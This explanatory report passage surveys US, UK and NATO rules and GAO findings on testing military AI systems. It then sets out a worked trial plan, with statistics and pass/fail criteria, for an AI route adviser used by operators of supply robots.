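The US rules are most specific about what to evaluate. DoD's manual for operational testing requires the test strategy for an AI-enabled system to describe how testers will evaluate the human-machine team. Testers must find out how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it operates outside the conditions it was built for. They must also check whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission, and whether the instructions are adequate. The strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes that may require new tests. The manual sets no pass marks for any of this. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, so it wouldn't apply to a route adviser built that way.

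For earlier, developmental tests, the Department of Defense (DoD) has a nonbinding guidebook on autonomous systems that recommends using more than questionnaires. Where a person approves each action, it recommends testing whether the display lets that person make an informed choice. Where a person only supervises, it recommends checking whether the system raises an alert when something is wrong and whether the person responds effectively. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for testing teamwork and calibrated trust during development to avoid costly rework.

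British policy has stricter wording on evidence. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) requires developers to define performance targets for the conditions of use and to demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. If AI supplements or replaces an existing method, developers must also consider that method's targets, which makes a comparison with current practice hard to avoid. Users must take part in testing, including after software updates and retraining. The policy also treats training as essential for calibrating trust, and calls for it to include unusual situations that force the team to fall back on other ways of working. The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for putting the policy into practice. According to Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, the handbook describes assurance as a repeated cycle instead of a single check.

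NATO had less to offer testers when the British policy came out. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was still developing a certification standard for responsible AI, according to the Ministry of Defence.

Requirements only work if somebody carries them out. The Defense News article *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered the Pentagon's independent test office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30, though staffing had recovered to 45 by that September. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. GAO found that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults had increased, but it found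 no confirmed case.

Another GAO report, from October 2026, looked at ten military AI projects. Officials from three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Without monitoring, nobody will know when an update has made the test results obsolete. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that GAO had also found that the policies for most major weapons programmes largely lacked repeated testing and continuous feedback from users.

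The Pentagon has recently asked companies for evaluation tools that, among other things, show whether people and AI together achieve better mission results than either alone, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. This request fills a gap in the earlier rules.

### A plan for four robots and a route adviser

Suppose a supply platoon's operators each supervise four ground robots and plan the routes themselves on a map. A company offers an AI adviser that recommends a route for each robot, and the operator accepts or rejects each recommendation. The platoon's commander has to decide whether to use the adviser in daylight on the local roads and tracks. The trial plan uses one measure from each of the five classes that Pina and colleagues proposed.

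| Class | Measure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mission effectiveness | Loads delivered on time, out of 20 | Decides whether the adviser helps |
| Human behaviour | Dangerous recommendations accepted, out of 5 per soldier | Decides whether it is safe enough |
| Behaviour of the platform | Loads delivered on time if the software accepts every recommendation itself | Shows what the operator's approval adds |
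| Precursors of behaviour | Raw NASA-TLX rating after each run | Helps explain the results |
| Collaboration | The soldier's forecast of how many of the next 20 routes will be passable, on roads and in mud | Helps explain wrong acceptances |

The trial includes no awareness questions because the commander's decision doesn't depend on what operators can recall. If operators accept dangerous routes and the reason is unclear, a later trial can add pauses and questions.

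Twenty-four soldiers take part, none of whom helped develop the adviser. The smallest gain that would interest the commander is one more on-time load per run. In a pilot with other soldiers, the standard deviation of on-time loads was 2, so this gain is half a standard deviation. Detecting a gain of that size requires 21 soldiers, which leaves three in reserve.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
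| Week 1 | Pilot runs; the company delivers the final version, and nobody changes it afterwards |
| Week 2 | Each soldier trains with both methods until able to pass the same test |
| Week 3, runs 1 and 2 | Each soldier completes one simulated 40-minute mission with the adviser and one without |
| Week 3, run 3 | The adviser makes 25 recommendations, five of which the evaluator has replaced with dangerous ones |
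| Week 4 | Eight of the soldiers repeat runs 1 and 2 outdoors with real robots |

The first two runs use two missions of similar difficulty. Six soldiers get each combination of mission and order, so neither an easier mission nor practice can favour the adviser. The dangerous routes appear only in the third run because they would lower the delivery score and make soldiers suspicious in later runs. They should be realistic, like the errors planted in battle plans. For instance, a route could rely on a map from before a flood. The evaluator should check whether soldiers accept the first dangerous route more often than the last, to see whether meeting so many makes them unusually careful.

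Either of two results would fail the system. The first is a gain in deliveries too small to distinguish from chance, with a 95 percent confidence interval that includes zero. With 24 soldiers and the figures above, the interval extends about 0.65 loads either side of the average gain, so an average gain of one load would pass this test and half a load would fail.

The second is that soldiers accept five or more of the 120 dangerous routes. The commander has decided that soldiers may accept at most 10 percent of such routes. If all 120 answers were independent, up to six acceptances would show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 10 percent. Allowing for a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same soldier lowers that maximum to about four. Even soldiers whose true rate is 5 percent will probably fail. The commander can reduce that risk by paying for a larger trial,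 but not by raising the maximum after seeing the results.

If soldiers deliver 1.4 more loads with the adviser but accept nine dangerous routes, the system fails, even if the soldiers like it. If seven of those nine routes were based on old maps, the company could show the map's age beside each route, and the evaluator could repeat the third run with new soldiers and new routes.

Even if both results are good, the field runs can give the commander reason to delay approval. Eight soldiers are too few to confirm the gain, but enough to reveal a large change in how people work. For example, soldiers who accepted routes within seconds in the simulator may stop each real robot to look through its camera first. The simulator results would then overstate the gain, and the commander would need more field runs before deciding.
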